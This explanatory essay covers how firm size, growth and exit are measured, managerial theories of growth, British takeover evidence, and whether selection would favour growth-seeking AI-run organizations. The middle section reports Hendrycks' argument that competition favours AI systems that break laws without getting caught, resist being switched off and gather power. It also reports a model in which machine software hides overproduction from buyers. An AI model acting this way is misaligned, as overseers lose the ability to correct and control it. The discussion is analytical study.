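# Firm Size, Growth and Survival, and Whether Selection Would Favour Growth-Seeking Organizations Run by AI

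## How firm size, growth and survival are measured

Economists, management researchers and sociologists of organizations study which businesses expand, which disappear, and how strongly a firm's size and past growth are related to its chance of survival. This research dates back at least to 1931, when the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed that a firm's expected proportional growth does not depend on its size. Economists have been testing this claim, known as Gibrat's law, ever since. Governments follow the results to learn where new jobs come from, and founders and investors follow them because most new firms do not last ten years. Researchers disagree about whether competition rewards firms that pursue growth or firms that are profitable or efficient, and some think outcomes depend mostly on luck.

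Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure firms. Two researchers can study the same firms and reach opposite conclusions because they measure size or define closure differently.

### Firms, establishments and size

The Census Bureau's *About this Program*, a guide to the official American statistics on business openings and closings, defines an establishment as a fixed physical location and a firm as all the locations under one company's operational control. A bakery company with a head office and eleven shops is one firm with twelve establishments. Haltiwanger, Jarmin and Miranda (2010) point out in *Who Creates Jobs?* that a national retail chain expands mainly by opening stores, not by enlarging the stores it has. In data on establishments alone, the growth of one large, old firm would look like the opening of many small new businesses.

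Researchers usually measure a firm's size by its employees, sales or assets. The bakery company might have 200 employees, sell £10 million of bread and cake a year, and own ovens, vans, buildings and cash worth £4 million. Each measure has drawbacks. American statisticians count everyone on the payroll in the pay period that includes 12 March, so a part-timer adds as much to the total as a full-timer, and the owner of an unincorporated business is left out. Sales are a poor guide to how much of the work a firm does itself, since a wholesaler can have huge sales and a tiny staff. The value of assets depends on accounting rules, such as how quickly a firm writes down its ovens.

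Choosing between sales and employees as the measure of size is fairly easy for very young firms. Coad, Frankish and Storey (2019), in *Too fast to live?*, followed 6,578 new British businesses through their accounts at Barclays Bank. They used sales because most new ventures start with no employees. Hiring the first employee is a large jump, not a gradual change. The choice is harder for established firms, and it can change the results. Giannoulakis and Sakellaris (2021), in *Firm Dynamics by Age and Size Classes*, studied about 80,500 Greek firms between 1998 and 2014. Among firms of the same age, larger ones grew more slowly when measured by sales but faster when measured by employees.

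### Growth rates

A firm's growth rate is the proportional change in its size over a period. Most researchers calculate it as a difference of natural logarithms:

growth = ln(size this year) − ln(size last year)

Suppose the bakery company goes from 200 to 220 employees, from £10 million to £12 million in sales, and from £4 million to £3.8 million in assets. Its growth rates are 0.095, 0.182 and −0.051. For small changes, these are close to the ordinary percentages (10, 20 and −5). Logarithms are used because they make gains and losses cancel. A firm that doubles one year and halves the next has growth rates of 0.693 and −0.693, which add up to zero. In ordinary percentages, it grows by 100% and then by −50%, an average of 25% a year, even though it is back at its original size.

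Zero has no logarithm, so the formula cannot be used for a firm that has just opened or closed. The usual solution, given in the Census Bureau's *BDS Methodology*, is to divide the change in employment by the average of the two years' employment. The bakery's growth from 200 to 220 is then 20/210, again 0.095. A firm that opens has a growth rate of +2 and a firm that closes has a growth rate of −2, whatever its size.

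The definition of a "high-growth firm" depends on such choices. Eurostat (2024), the European Union's statistical office, defines it as a firm that starts with at least ten employees and then increases its staff by more than 10% a year for three years. An earlier recommendation from Eurostat and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, set the threshold at 20% and allowed growth to be measured in either sales or employees. Growth in one measure correlates only weakly with growth in another (*New Venture Growth*), so a firm often qualifies by one measure but not by others.

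### Exit

Exit is a firm's disappearance from the data. *Growth paths and routes to exit* (Coad and Kato, 2019) divides it into merger, voluntary liquidation and bankruptcy. In a merger, the firm becomes part of another firm. In a voluntary liquidation, the owners close a business that can still pay its debts. In a bankruptcy, the firm cannot repay what it owes and stops operating. Some owners liquidate voluntarily because they retire, fall ill or find a better-paid job, and others because they expect bankruptcy. Coad and Kato say the latter is common among small Japanese firms because the legal bankruptcy process is too costly for them.

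Mergers are the more serious problem for studying failure, because a buyer may pay a high price for a thriving firm or buy a failing one cheaply. In Japan the typical merger is a rescue, while successful sales are much more common in the United States. Coad and Kato cite a study in which firms that exited through merger or acquisition had, on average, about twice as many employees as firms that failed.

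Suppose that 6 of 100 large firms and 6 of 100 small firms disappear in a year. Five of the large firms merged and one went bankrupt, while one of the small firms merged and five went bankrupt. The failure rate is 1% for the large firms and 5% for the small ones, but a researcher who counts every disappearance as a death would conclude that size gives no protection.

Official statisticians therefore try to exclude mergers. According to the Census Bureau's *BDS FAQ*, a firm death in the American figures means that the firm and all its establishments cease operations, so a company that disappears in a merger does not count. Eurostat has the same rule and also waits two years in case the business starts up again. Telling real entry and exit from mergers, changes of owner or changes of legal form is laborious, and in the OECD study *Business Dynamics in Europe* this difficulty had sizeable effects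 on the results. Mergers also distort measured growth, because the buyer's staff and sales jump overnight. The Eurostat-OECD manual for compiling these statistics recommends removing such buyers from the list of high-growth firms.

Coad, Frankish and Storey used a bank's records and counted a firm as having exited when its account closed, unless the bank could see that the owner had moved to a rival bank. As a stricter test of failure, they also recorded default on debts to the bank, which is much rarer than account closure.

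### Hazard rates and survival curves

The hazard rate is the probability that a firm which has survived so far exits in the next period. If 1,000 firms open in the same year and each faces a hazard of 10% a year, 100 close in the first year and 90 of the remaining 900 close in the second. After five years, about 590 are still open. A survival curve plots the share of the original firms left at each age. With a constant hazard *h*, the share left after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, here 0.9^5 = 0.59. The number of closures falls every year even though the risk to each firm stays the same, so a raw count of closures is a poor guide to risk.

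In practice, a firm's hazard changes with its age. We can calculate the hazard for each year from Coad and colleagues' Barclays figures by dividing the number of firms lost during the year by the number open at its start.

| End of year | Firms left if the hazard is always 10% | Barclays firms left | Barclays hazard during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 6,578 | |
| 1 | 900 | 5,524 | 16% |
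| 2 | 810 | 4,162 | 25% |
| 3 | 729 | 3,211 | 23% |
| 4 | 656 | 2,593 | 19% |
| 5 | 590 | 2,152 | 17% |
| 6 | 531 | 1,823 | 15% |
| 7 | 478 | 1,604 | 12% |
| 8 | 430 | 1,424 | 11% |
| 9 | 387 | 1,311 | 8% |
| 10 | 349 | 1,208 | 8% |

About 18% of the Barclays firms were still open after ten years, compared with the 35% that would remain at a constant hazard of 10% a year. Their hazard was highest in the second year and then fell. The firms may have become better at their business, but the hazard would also fall if the weakest firms closed first, even if no firm improved.

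### Errors that distort comparisons

Survivorship bias arises when a researcher measures only the firms that lasted. Suppose that half of 100 small firms and half of 100 large firms grow by 20%, and the rest shrink by 20%. Every large firm survives, but half of the shrinking small firms close. Among the firms still open, the small ones grew by 6.7% on average and the large ones not at all, so small firms seem to grow faster. If we count each closure as a loss of 100%, the average small firm shrank by 20%. Both figures are correct, but the first describes only the small firms that stayed open, while the second is what the owner of a small firm could have expected at the start of the year.

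The Barclays cohort has the same problem. Median sales were just under £39,000 in the first year and about £65,000 in the tenth, yet the median growth rate in the years between was never above 0.053 and was negative in three of them. Most of the rise in median sales probably comes from small firms dropping out.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high or low measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. For example, two cafés might each normally employ ten people, but by chance one has 8 staff this March and the other has 12, and next March the numbers are swapped. A researcher who sorts the cafés by starting size finds that the small one grew by 50% and the large one shrank by a third, although neither café's normal size has changed. Sorting by final size gives the reverse, a large café that grew and a small one that shrank.

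Milton Friedman, quoted by Haltiwanger and colleagues, called this type of error "the most common fallacy in the statistical analysis of economic data". It affected the early American studies that credited small firms with most new jobs. The standard remedy is to sort firms by the average of their starting and final size, which puts both cafés in the same class at ten employees. It is imperfect because a firm that really does grow from 10 employees to 200 is placed in a class in between, where it spent little time. Okolie (2004), in *Why size class methodology matters*, compared ways of sorting firms in official American job data and found that they gave sharply different pictures of employment growth.

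A subtler error is to hold the wrong variable constant. Holding a variable constant means comparing only firms that are alike in it, and this is often right. If software firms both grow faster and fail more often than bakeries, one should compare software firms with software firms. But it is a mistake to hold constant a variable through which the cause produces its effect, which statisticians call a "bad control". Coad and colleagues give the example of drivers with the same level of alcohol in their blood. Among them, the number of beers they drank would probably make no difference to their driving, but this would not show that beer is harmless, because beer affects driving by raising that level.

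Suppose that fast growth drains cash, so that 50 of 100 fast-growing firms run short of it but only 10 of 100 slow-growing ones do. Half of all firms short of cash fail, and a tenth of the others. Then 30 of the fast growers fail (25 plus 5) and 14 of the slow growers (5 plus 9), so fast growth more than doubles the risk. Controlling for cash hides this effect, because fast and slow growers fail at the same rate within each group: 50% among firms short of cash and 10% among the rest. Yet growth still causes the extra failures, by making more firms run short of cash. The same error can also hide a benefit of growth. Coad and colleagues raise this objection to two studies that found growth harmful on average, one controlling for the firm's final size and the other for its return on assets.

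### Where the data come from

Business registers are the broadest source. National statistical offices compile them largely from tax records and use them to follow nearly every employer in a country over time. The American series goes back to the 1970s. But registers miss many very small and short-lived firms. The American figures leave out the self-employed and any firm that opens and closes between one March and the next. In Britain, the standard administrative data would leave out a business with sales below the value added tax threshold, which was £58,000 a year in 2004. More than half of the Barclays firms had sales below that threshold in their first year.

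Bank records cover these tiny firms. They show all the money paid into a firm's account, though not any cash the owner keeps out of it, and nobody has to fill in a survey. Barclays' customers included more than a fifth of all businesses in England and Wales with sales of up to £1 million. Bank records don't cover larger firms or go back many years.

Company accounts include profits, debts and assets, which registers mostly lack. The best-known collection, Compustat, covers listed companies, whose shares trade on a stock exchange. These firms are large and have already survived the years in which most firms disappear. Credit agencies also collect accounts from unlisted companies, as in the Greek data, where about 99.5% of the firms are private. Such files still tend to miss the smallest businesses. Coad and Kato found very few exits in a Japanese credit agency's files, which contain no sole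 proprietors, whereas in other countries up to half of new firms disappear within three years.

Much of the research describes either very small new firms or listed companies, and a result from one group may not hold for the other. A business with £40,000 in sales can fail because of a single unpaid invoice, while a listed company short of cash can borrow or issue shares. Coad and colleagues, for example, cite work from the 1990s in which slow growth was associated with lower survival among small and medium-sized firms but was unrelated to survival among large ones.

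## The view that selection favours organizations that seek growth

A growth-seeking organization pursues expansion beyond the point that maximizes its value to its owners. Suppose two bakery companies each make £400,000 a year in profit. The first pays the money to its owners, who invest it elsewhere at 7%. The second spends it on new shops that return 4%. The second company's owners end up poorer, but the company has more shops every year. If both companies survive, the second will eventually own most of the shops.

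Some writers on AI think this effect will be much stronger among AI-run organizations, in which AI systems make the main operating and strategic decisions. Human managers may also want a bigger company for the pay and prestige, but they retire, and their successors may have other aims. An AI system does not retire, and its owner can copy it exactly.

### Competition between companies that use AI

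Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection can act on products and companies as well as living things. He uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin, none of which requires genes: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. In one of his examples, Google's Chrome won users from Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Microsoft's present browser, Edge, is based on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a rival's product even though browsers do not reproduce.

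He expects competition between companies to drive the process. A company first gives an AI system narrow tasks and checks its work. After months without a mistake, the managers check less and set vaguer goals, and eventually they give the system access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose business to those that don't. In a magazine article, *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), he describes this continuing until the chief executive's role is largely nominal and "autonomous AI corporations" run the economy.

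Hendrycks expects selection to favour AI systems with certain traits. A system with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so he expects it to do better on the whole. Managers are more likely to switch off a system that is easy to switch off. A system that gathers money and influence is better at whatever task it has, which gives its owner a reason to keep it. He calls the end point "fitness convergence", where systems with any goal besides their own spread lose to systems with no other goal. If the same applied to companies, a firm that pays dividends, or makes its products better than customers will pay for, would lose ground to a firm that spends everything on expansion.

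This is an argument from analogy, and Hendrycks presents his company story as speculative. He gives no figures on how fast different kinds of company grow or how often they fail. More options help a company only if it uses them well, since an illegal scheme can lead to a ruinous fine and rapid expansion can lead to bankruptcy. Critics, for instance in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that people would still choose which systems to copy and might choose docile ones.

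### Machines that make more machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Ely and Szentes (2024), turns a similar idea into a mathematical model. Each firm in the economy runs one machine on electricity. The machine can produce consumer goods or new machines, and is used up in the process. The firm decides how much electricity to buy, but the machine's software controls how the output is divided. The software directs the machine to make *h* new machines first and turn whatever is left into consumer goods. It also copies itself onto every new machine.

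The best value of *h* for people is 1, because each machine then replaces itself and everything else goes to consumers. Suppose a copying error produces some machines with *h* = 1.01. A hundred of them make 101 machines with the same software. If they keep getting as much electricity as the others, their number doubles in about 70 rounds. The outcome then depends on how much buyers know about the software.

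If buyers can read the software perfectly, machines with different software can sell at different prices, and the price of the over-producing machines can fall to zero. A firm that owns one then earns nothing from the extra copies, so it buys less electricity. The machine makes no more than one copy, and the faulty software does not spread. But Ely and Szentes show that if all machines still sell for the same price, the faulty ones spread even when buyers can read the software.

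If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines sell for the same price and get the same amount of electricity. Software that favours growth makes more copies and takes over, until machines make only machines and people have nothing to consume. Electricity is limited, though, so by then each machine gets only enough to make one replacement, and the economy has stopped growing.

The third case lies in between. Buyers see how many copies a machine's parent made, with some random error that is never larger than *a*. A normal parent makes one copy, so any reading above 1 + *a* exposes a faulty one. Ely and Szentes take the worst case for the faulty software, in which buyers destroy all the copies whenever this happens. The average number of copies that escape is then

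*h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)

where *G*(*x*) is the probability that the error is below *x*. Suppose that the error is at most 0.1 and that larger errors are steadily less likely, with their probability falling in a straight line to zero at 0.1. Software with *h* = 1.05 is exposed 12.5% of the time. It leaves 0.92 copies on average and dies out. Software with *h* = 1.01 is exposed only 0.5% of the time, leaves 1.005 copies and spreads. As *h* gets closer to 1, the gain in copies shrinks, but the risk of exposure shrinks faster. Ely and Szentes prove that some slightly faulty software will therefore always get through, however small *a* is, and that the only stable outcome is again the one with no consumer goods.

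The proof shows which software wins in the end but not how long that takes. In this example the faulty software needs about 140 rounds to double its numbers. If the readings were ten times as precise, even the fastest-growing faulty software would need about 14,000 rounds. The proof also relies on large errors being rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, software with *h* = 1.01 would be exposed 5% of the time and die out, and all other software with *h* above 1 would die out too.

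*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, questioned other assumptions in an earlier draft. It might be harder for machines to keep multiplying if their costs rose with their numbers, and owners could offer machines better terms for good behaviour as well as destroying those that behaved badly.

All the firms in this model maximize profit. The tendency to expand is in the machines, and it spreads because buyers cannot see exactly what they are buying. A similar tendency could spread among AI-run companies if investors cannot tell useful expansion from expansion for its own sake. But the firms in the model do not differ in size, and none goes bankrupt by expanding too fast, so the model does not show whether a growth-seeking company would outlast or outgrow its rivals.

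### Five premises

For selection to favour growth-seeking organizations run by AI, five things have to be true:

1. Organizations differ lastingly in how strongly they seek growth.
2. Seeking growth produces growth.
3. Growth lowers the risk of exit, or expansion outweighs the added risk.
4. The trait is kept and copied.
5. All this holds when AI systems run the organization.

Premise 1 requires differences in growth to last. If a company expands hard for three years and then cuts back for three, there is no lasting trait for selection to act on. Premise 2 can fail because a company that wants to grow still has to find customers, staff and money. The first four premises can be tested on human firms, but premise 5 is about organizations with hardly any record yet.

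AI probably strengthens the argument most at premise 4. Human companies copy each other badly, since a rival can see that a firm is expanding but not all the habits and decisions behind it. Software can pass to a new company unchanged. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested selection with copying on a small scale. They had 20 copies of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their standing instructions, solve arithmetic problems for pay. When one went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new copy that had a reworded version of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

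In one market, wrong answers cost money, and the share of correct answers rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, wrong answers were free but each unit of text the model wrote cost money. By the end, the copies wrote about half as much, and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. When the researchers replaced copies at random instead, accuracy rose to 67%, so the rewording alone did not cause the fall. The model's instructions never mentioned the payment rules or the risk of bankruptcy.

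Wrong answers spread in the market that charged for text because they tended to be short, not because the market rewarded errors. Growth-seeking could likewise spread as a by-product of something that markets do reward. But the researchers wrote the copying rule and based it on profit, and a successful copy could not expand because each one answered a single question per round. The experiment supports premise 4 under favourable conditions and has no bearing on premises 2 and 3.

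### Selection by survival and selection by expansion

Premise 3 allows growth-seekers to win in two ways. In selection by survival, they become a larger share of all firms because fewer of them exit. In selection by expansion, they gain a larger share of activity, such as employment or sales, because the survivors get bigger. One share can rise while the other falls.

Suppose an economy starts with 1,000 growth-seeking firms and 1,000 others, each with 100 employees. Growth-seekers expand by 8% a year and have a hazard of 6%. The others expand by 3% and have a hazard of 3%. These rates are assumed for illustration.

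| Year | Growth-seeking firms left | Other firms left | Growth-seekers' share of firms | Growth-seekers' share of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 539 | 737 | 42% | 54% |
| 25 | 213 | 467 | 31% | 60% |
| 50 | 45 | 218 | 17% | 69% |
| 100 | 2 | 48 | 4% | 83% |

After 50 years, growth-seekers are about 17% of the surviving firms but account for about 69% of activity. Surviving growth-seekers average about 4,700 employees, compared with about 440 for the other survivors.

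To calculate the share of activity, we first find how much each group's total activity changes in a year. If firms in a group grow at rate *g* and have a hazard of *h* (no longer the number of copies), the total is multiplied each year by

*m* = (1 + *g*)(1 − *h*)

This is 1.08 × 0.94 = 1.0152 for growth-seekers and 1.03 × 0.97 = 0.9991 for the others. If growth-seekers start with a share *s* of activity, their share after *t* years is

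*s* *m*₁^*t* / (*s* *m*₁^*t* + (1 − *s*) *m*₂^*t*)

where *m*₁ is the growth-seekers' multiplier and *m*₂ is that of the others. The same formula gives the share of firms if we set *g* to zero and let *s* be the starting share of firms.

In this example, growth-seekers gain activity only if their hazard stays below about 7.5%. At 8%, they would hold 43% of activity after 50 years instead of 69%. The example also leaves out new firms and mergers. If a rival buys a growth-seeking firm, the firm's activity passes to the rival instead of vanishing.

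Luck also matters more as time passes. After 100 years, the growth-seekers' 83% share of activity depends on about two enormous firms, and there is about a 13% chance that no growth-seeking firm is left.

The formula assumes that firms fail independently, a few each year. Firms that expand on borrowed money may instead fail together when credit dries up. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a model in which all members of a population face the same good and bad periods. The type with the highest average *logarithm* of growth eventually dominates, and it may not be the type with the highest average growth. Suppose that growth-seekers' total activity rises by 12% in a normal year and halves in a crisis, and that each year has a one in ten chance of a crisis. Their average growth is 5.8% a year. But in a decade with one crisis their activity rises by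 only 39%, while firms that grow by a steady 4% a year gain 48%, so the steady firms dominate in the long run.

Which share matters depends on what is being predicted. Hendrycks is worried about what the most influential AI systems will be like, so the share of activity is the relevant one for his argument. In the example economy, growth-seekers come to employ most of the workers, but a researcher who counted surviving firms would conclude that growth-seeking was dying out.

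## Managerial theories of growth and the evidence from takeovers

A company can only expand at its owners' expense if someone else decides how it spends its money. In 1932 the American lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described how this had come about in the largest corporations, where so many people held shares that no owner could control the company and salaried managers made the decisions. From the 1950s economists built theories around what those managers want. The theories bear on the first two of the five premises, that companies differ in how strongly they seek growth and that seeking growth produces it. They also bear on survival, because a company that expands too much may lose its independence in a takeover.

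### Why managers might prefer growth

The economist William Baumol gave the idea one of its first mathematical forms. Chirat (2020), in *The correspondence between Baumol and Galbraith (1957–1958)*, traces it to an exchange of letters. John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that big corporations keep their prices steady to reduce uncertainty, and so earn less than they could. Baumol objected that this explained why prices were stable but not their level, and suggested that managers try to maximize sales revenue. Galbraith replied that Baumol's draft used sales to explain prices but profit to explain investment. On 17 January 1958 Baumol proposed a compromise, which he published later that year, in which managers maximize sales revenue as long as profit does not fall below an acceptable minimum.

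Suppose a bakery company makes its highest possible profit, £1 million, on sales of £10 million. With lower prices it could sell £12 million at a profit of £700,000. If £700,000 is the least its shareholders will accept, Baumol's manager cuts prices to get the extra sales. Now suppose the rent goes up by £100,000. A manager who maximizes profit leaves prices alone, because the same prices are still the most profitable. Baumol's manager has to raise prices and give up some sales to get profit back to the minimum.

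Baumol argued that managers care about sales partly because falling sales put off customers, retailers and lenders, which hurts the owners as well. He thought they also had reasons of their own, since their pay and the scope of their jobs depend more directly on the company's size than on its profit.

Edith Penrose's *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959) focused more on what limits growth. A firm can hire new managers, but not ones who already know the firm and are used to working together. Its existing managers have to train the newcomers, which leaves them less time for other work. Economists call this limit the Penrose effect. If ten managers can each train one newcomer every two years without neglecting their other work, the team can at most double in that time, however much money the firm has. Once the newcomers have settled in, the firm has managerial time to spare and a reason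 to expand again. So for Penrose, some pressure to grow comes from the way firms work, even if nobody in them wants to run a larger one.

Oliver Williamson (1964) extended Baumol's argument from sales to spending. In his model, managers like large staffs, perks and money to invest as they please. He observed that in some companies with unstable sales, the number of office workers varied more over the business cycle than the number of factory workers. We would expect this if managers hire more office staff than they need in good years and lay off the extra staff when profits are low.

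According to *Valuation and Shareholder Wealth Maximization* (2022), a legal history, managers in this period had a more flattering view of themselves, as trustees who had to balance the interests of everyone with a stake in the corporation.

### What managers gain from size

If managers want bigger companies for their own benefit, bigger companies ought to pay them more. Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, compared the pay of the 1,000 highest-paid American chief executives in each year from 1992 to 2004 with the market value of their companies. Pay rose roughly with the cube root of size, so a company eight times as large paid its chief executive about twice as much. Earlier researchers had found the same relationship in many other datasets. When Gabaix and Landier compared each company only with itself in other years, the link was a little weaker, and a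 company that doubled in value paid its chief executive about 20% more.

This does not show that a chief executive can get a rise by enlarging the company, and Gabaix and Landier think he can't. In their model, a slightly better chief executive is worth more to a big company than to a small one, so big companies outbid small ones for the best people. The differences in talent are tiny. If the most talented chief executive replaced the 250th most talented, the company's value would rise by only 0.016%, yet the first earns more than six times as much as the 250th. On this account, a chief executive who doubles the size of the company by buying a rival is no more talented than before, so his pay should not change.

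Their data also count against Baumol's version of the motive. When they entered market value, earnings and sales together, only market value was associated with higher pay. Among companies with the same market value and earnings, those with higher sales paid slightly less.

Other evidence suggests that managers do benefit from expansion. The financial economist Michael Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, cites a study in which executives' pay rose faster when their companies' sales grew faster. He adds that many companies reward middle managers by promoting them, and that a company that isn't growing soon runs out of posts to promote them to. In a study of British takeovers, Michael Firth found that the acquiring companies' managers gained while their shareholders lost. The managers' gains are hard to explain as a reward for talent alone,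 unless boards mistook a large purchase for a sign of ability.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the rise in executive pay since the 1980s comes from companies growing. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat, in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, report that between 2007 and 2009 firm values fell by 17% and CEO pay by 28%, and that both rose by about a fifth over the next two years. But Bebchuk and Grinstein (2005), in *The Growth of Executive Pay*, calculate that average American executive pay in 2003 would have been about half as high if it had kept its 1993 relationship to size, performance and industry. Both findings concern the general level of executive pay, whereas a manager deciding whether to expand cares about his own pay.

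### Marris's model

The British economist Robin Marris modelled how far managers can pursue growth. In the early 1960s, both he and Baumol replaced the level of sales with a rate of growth as managers' goal. Marris put more weight than Baumol on how companies finance growth from their own profits, and he treated takeover as the main limit on growth. Koutsoyiannis (1975) describes two constraints in Marris's model, the capacity of the managerial team and the managers' desire to keep their jobs.

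The Penrose effect explains the first constraint. A company that grows faster has to spend more on finding customers and developing products, so its return on capital falls. The second constraint depends on the valuation ratio, the company's stock market value divided by the value of its capital. When the ratio is low, an outsider can buy the company cheaply, dismiss the managers and run it more profitably. The manager therefore chooses the fastest growth that keeps the ratio above a safe minimum.

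The following numbers are made up to show how this works. Suppose the return on capital is 0.15 − 10*g*², where *g* is the growth rate, and investors discount future income at 10% a year. A company that grows at rate *g* without borrowing or issuing shares has to reinvest *g* for every £1 of capital, and it pays out the rest as dividends. If dividends grow at *g* for ever, they are worth the next payment divided by the discount rate minus *g*. The valuation ratio is then

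*v* = (0.15 − *g* − 10*g*²) / (0.10 − *g*)

| Growth a year | Return on capital | Paid out as dividends | Valuation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 1.50 |
| 2% | 14.6% | 12.6% | 1.58 |
| 3% | 14.1% | 11.1% | 1.59 |
| 4% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 1.57 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 1.50 |
| 6% | 11.4% | 5.4% | 1.35 |
| 7% | 10.1% | 3.1% | 1.03 |

The ratio peaks at about 1.59 when the company grows by nearly 3% a year. If the manager is safe from takeover as long as the ratio is at least 1.35, he chooses 6% growth. For a company with £10 million of capital, that choice costs the shareholders about £2.4 million, or 15% of what their shares could be worth.

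After 20 years the company has about £32 million of capital, compared with £18 million if it had grown by 3% a year. It is also worth more (£43 million against £29 million), so the manager looks successful. The shareholders are still worse off, because their dividends start at half what they would have been with 3% growth and take about 25 years to catch up. The accounts don't show any obvious waste, because the company earns 11.4% on its capital and investors require only 10%. The waste comes from the last few percentage points of growth, which lower the return on everything the company owns.

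The safe ratio depends on what a takeover costs. Someone who buys this company at a ratio of 1.35 and slows its growth to 3% can raise its value by about 17%. The bid is profitable only if the fees and the premium paid to the old shareholders total less than that. Jensen reports that buyers paid average premiums of over 50% when they took American companies off the stock market in the 1980s. With a 50% premium, the safe ratio in the example would fall to about 1.06, and the manager could grow the company at almost 7%.

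*Takeovers and managerial choice* (1981), a chapter in a later book on growth in corporate economies, generalizes this arrangement. Its managers either maximize growth, provided the company survives outside interference, or trade off growth against the probability of survival. In such a model, growth-seekers survive only to the extent that shareholders and bidders cannot cheaply punish them.

### Singh's tests on British companies

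The Cambridge economist Ajit Singh tested the argument that takeovers act as a kind of natural selection, in which profitable companies buy unprofitable ones and improve them. He studied several hundred companies listed on the London Stock Exchange in 1955–60, and extended the work to 1967–70 in Singh (1975), *Take-Overs, Economic Natural Selection, and the Theory of the Firm*. Cosh and Hughes (2008), in *Takeovers after Takeovers*, summarize his results and the British research that followed.

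On average, the acquired companies were smaller and less profitable, grew more slowly and had lower valuation ratios than the companies that were not acquired. But the two groups overlapped so much that these averages were of little use in telling them apart. In 1967–70, classifying companies as acquired or surviving by profitability alone would have had a 46% chance of misclassifying a company, compared with 50% for guessing.

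Singh also compared the acquired companies with the companies that bought them. The table shows the gap between their averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely companies differ from one another. The acquired companies had the lower average in every case.

| Measure | Gap in 1955–60 | Gap in 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|
| Size (logarithm) | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Growth | 0.69 | 0.35 (not significant) |
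| Profitability, two-year average | 0.41 | 0.29 (not significant) |
| Change in profitability over two years | not measured | 0.70 |

If both groups follow a normal distribution, a gap of 1.5 means that a randomly chosen buyer is larger than a randomly chosen target about 86% of the time, while a gap of 0.29 means that the buyer is more profitable only about 58% of the time. The change in profitability mattered more than its level, so a company whose profits had just dropped was more likely to be taken over than one whose profits had always been modest.

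Takeovers did not generally make companies more profitable either. Singh compared each merged company with the two original companies combined, allowing for changes in their industry. Of the mergers in 1955–60, 66% were less profitable on this measure after one year and 77% after three. He concluded that the evidence for natural selection by takeover was "very weak".

Size separated the acquired companies from the survivors better than profitability did, and the largest companies were by far the least likely to be bought. This gives managers with poor profits an odd incentive to buy other companies, because growth is the best way to keep their own company independent and acquisitions are the quickest way to grow.

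These results fit Marris's view that managers have room to pursue growth, but they do not show that managers do so. Kuehn (1975), in *Takeover Raiders and The Growth Maximisation Hypothesis*, found that low-valued British companies were more at risk of takeover, as Marris assumed. He also concluded that data on acquired companies could not settle whether managers pursue growth or profit, because either kind of manager would want to avoid a low valuation.

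### Growing to avoid being bought

Later studies support Singh's point about size. Cosh and Hughes review ten studies of takeovers of British companies, covering 1948 to 1996, and all ten found that larger companies were less likely to be acquired. Andrew Dickerson and colleagues followed companies over time and found that making an acquisition lowered a company's chance of being acquired later, by 27% in 1948–70 and by 32% in 1975–90. They attribute this mainly to the company's increase in size.

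The same research group found that acquisitions reduced profitability. In 1,143 acquisitions between 1948 and 1977, the buyer's return on capital fell by about four percentage points, when the average for companies that made no acquisitions was 16.5%. Together, the two results suggest that growth made companies safer even when it reduced their profitability. However, companies that can afford to buy others may already be safer for reasons that don't show up in their accounts.

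Ordinary growth gave much less protection. Dickerson and colleagues calculated that in 1948–70 an extra £1 invested in new assets reduced the risk of takeover by only a third as much as an extra £1 of dividends, even counting the investment's effect on size.

Gorton, Kahl and Rosen (2006), in *Eat or Be Eaten*, explain how the fear of being bought can set off a wave of mergers. Their simplest model has three firms, and a firm can buy only a smaller one. Suppose the firms are worth £100 million, £80 million and £40 million. A change in technology may soon make it profitable for the largest firm to buy the second. If the second firm buys the third now, it becomes the largest and can't be bought.

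Suppose this purchase would cost the second firm's shareholders £10 million. There is a 30% chance that the technology will change. If it does, the largest firm will pay a premium of £15 million for the second firm, whose manager will lose a job he values at £1 million over and above his shares. If he owns 1% of the firm, buying the third firm costs him £100,000. Not buying it costs him an average of £300,000 in lost job benefits, less his £45,000 share of the expected premium. So he buys it. If he owned 5% of the firm, the purchase would cost him £500,000 and he would wait.

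One defensive purchase makes other firms more vulnerable, so in larger versions of the model they start buying too. A manager who cares mostly about the share price may also make acquisitions, to make the firm a more attractive target and earn a premium. Growth by acquisition is therefore poor evidence that a manager values growth for its own sake.

Gorton and colleagues predicted that firms would make more acquisitions in industries with many medium-sized firms, defined as those with 5% to 30% of the assets of the largest. In American data for 1983–2003, firms were 2.2 percentage points more likely to make an acquisition in the next year when their industry's share of medium-sized firms was one standard deviation higher. The average chance was 11.8%. This supports the prediction about industries but does not show why any particular manager made a purchase.

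The British study *Corporate Darwinism* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2021) reports that only 19 of 1,513 companies listed in 1948 were still listed and independent 70 years later, and that takeovers accounted for 83% of the disappearances. Most of the 19 were already large in 1948, but eight of the 19 grew more slowly than the economy, so size seems to have mattered more than continued growth.

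### Debt, hostile bids and private equity

Jensen predicted that growth-seeking would be worst in companies with a lot of cash and few good ways to invest it, especially in industries that needed to shrink. He defined free cash flow as the cash left over once a company has paid for every project that earns more than its cost of capital. Handing this money to shareholders leaves managers with less to control, and means they have to ask investors for more when they need it. So they tend to spend it on poor projects or on buying other companies.

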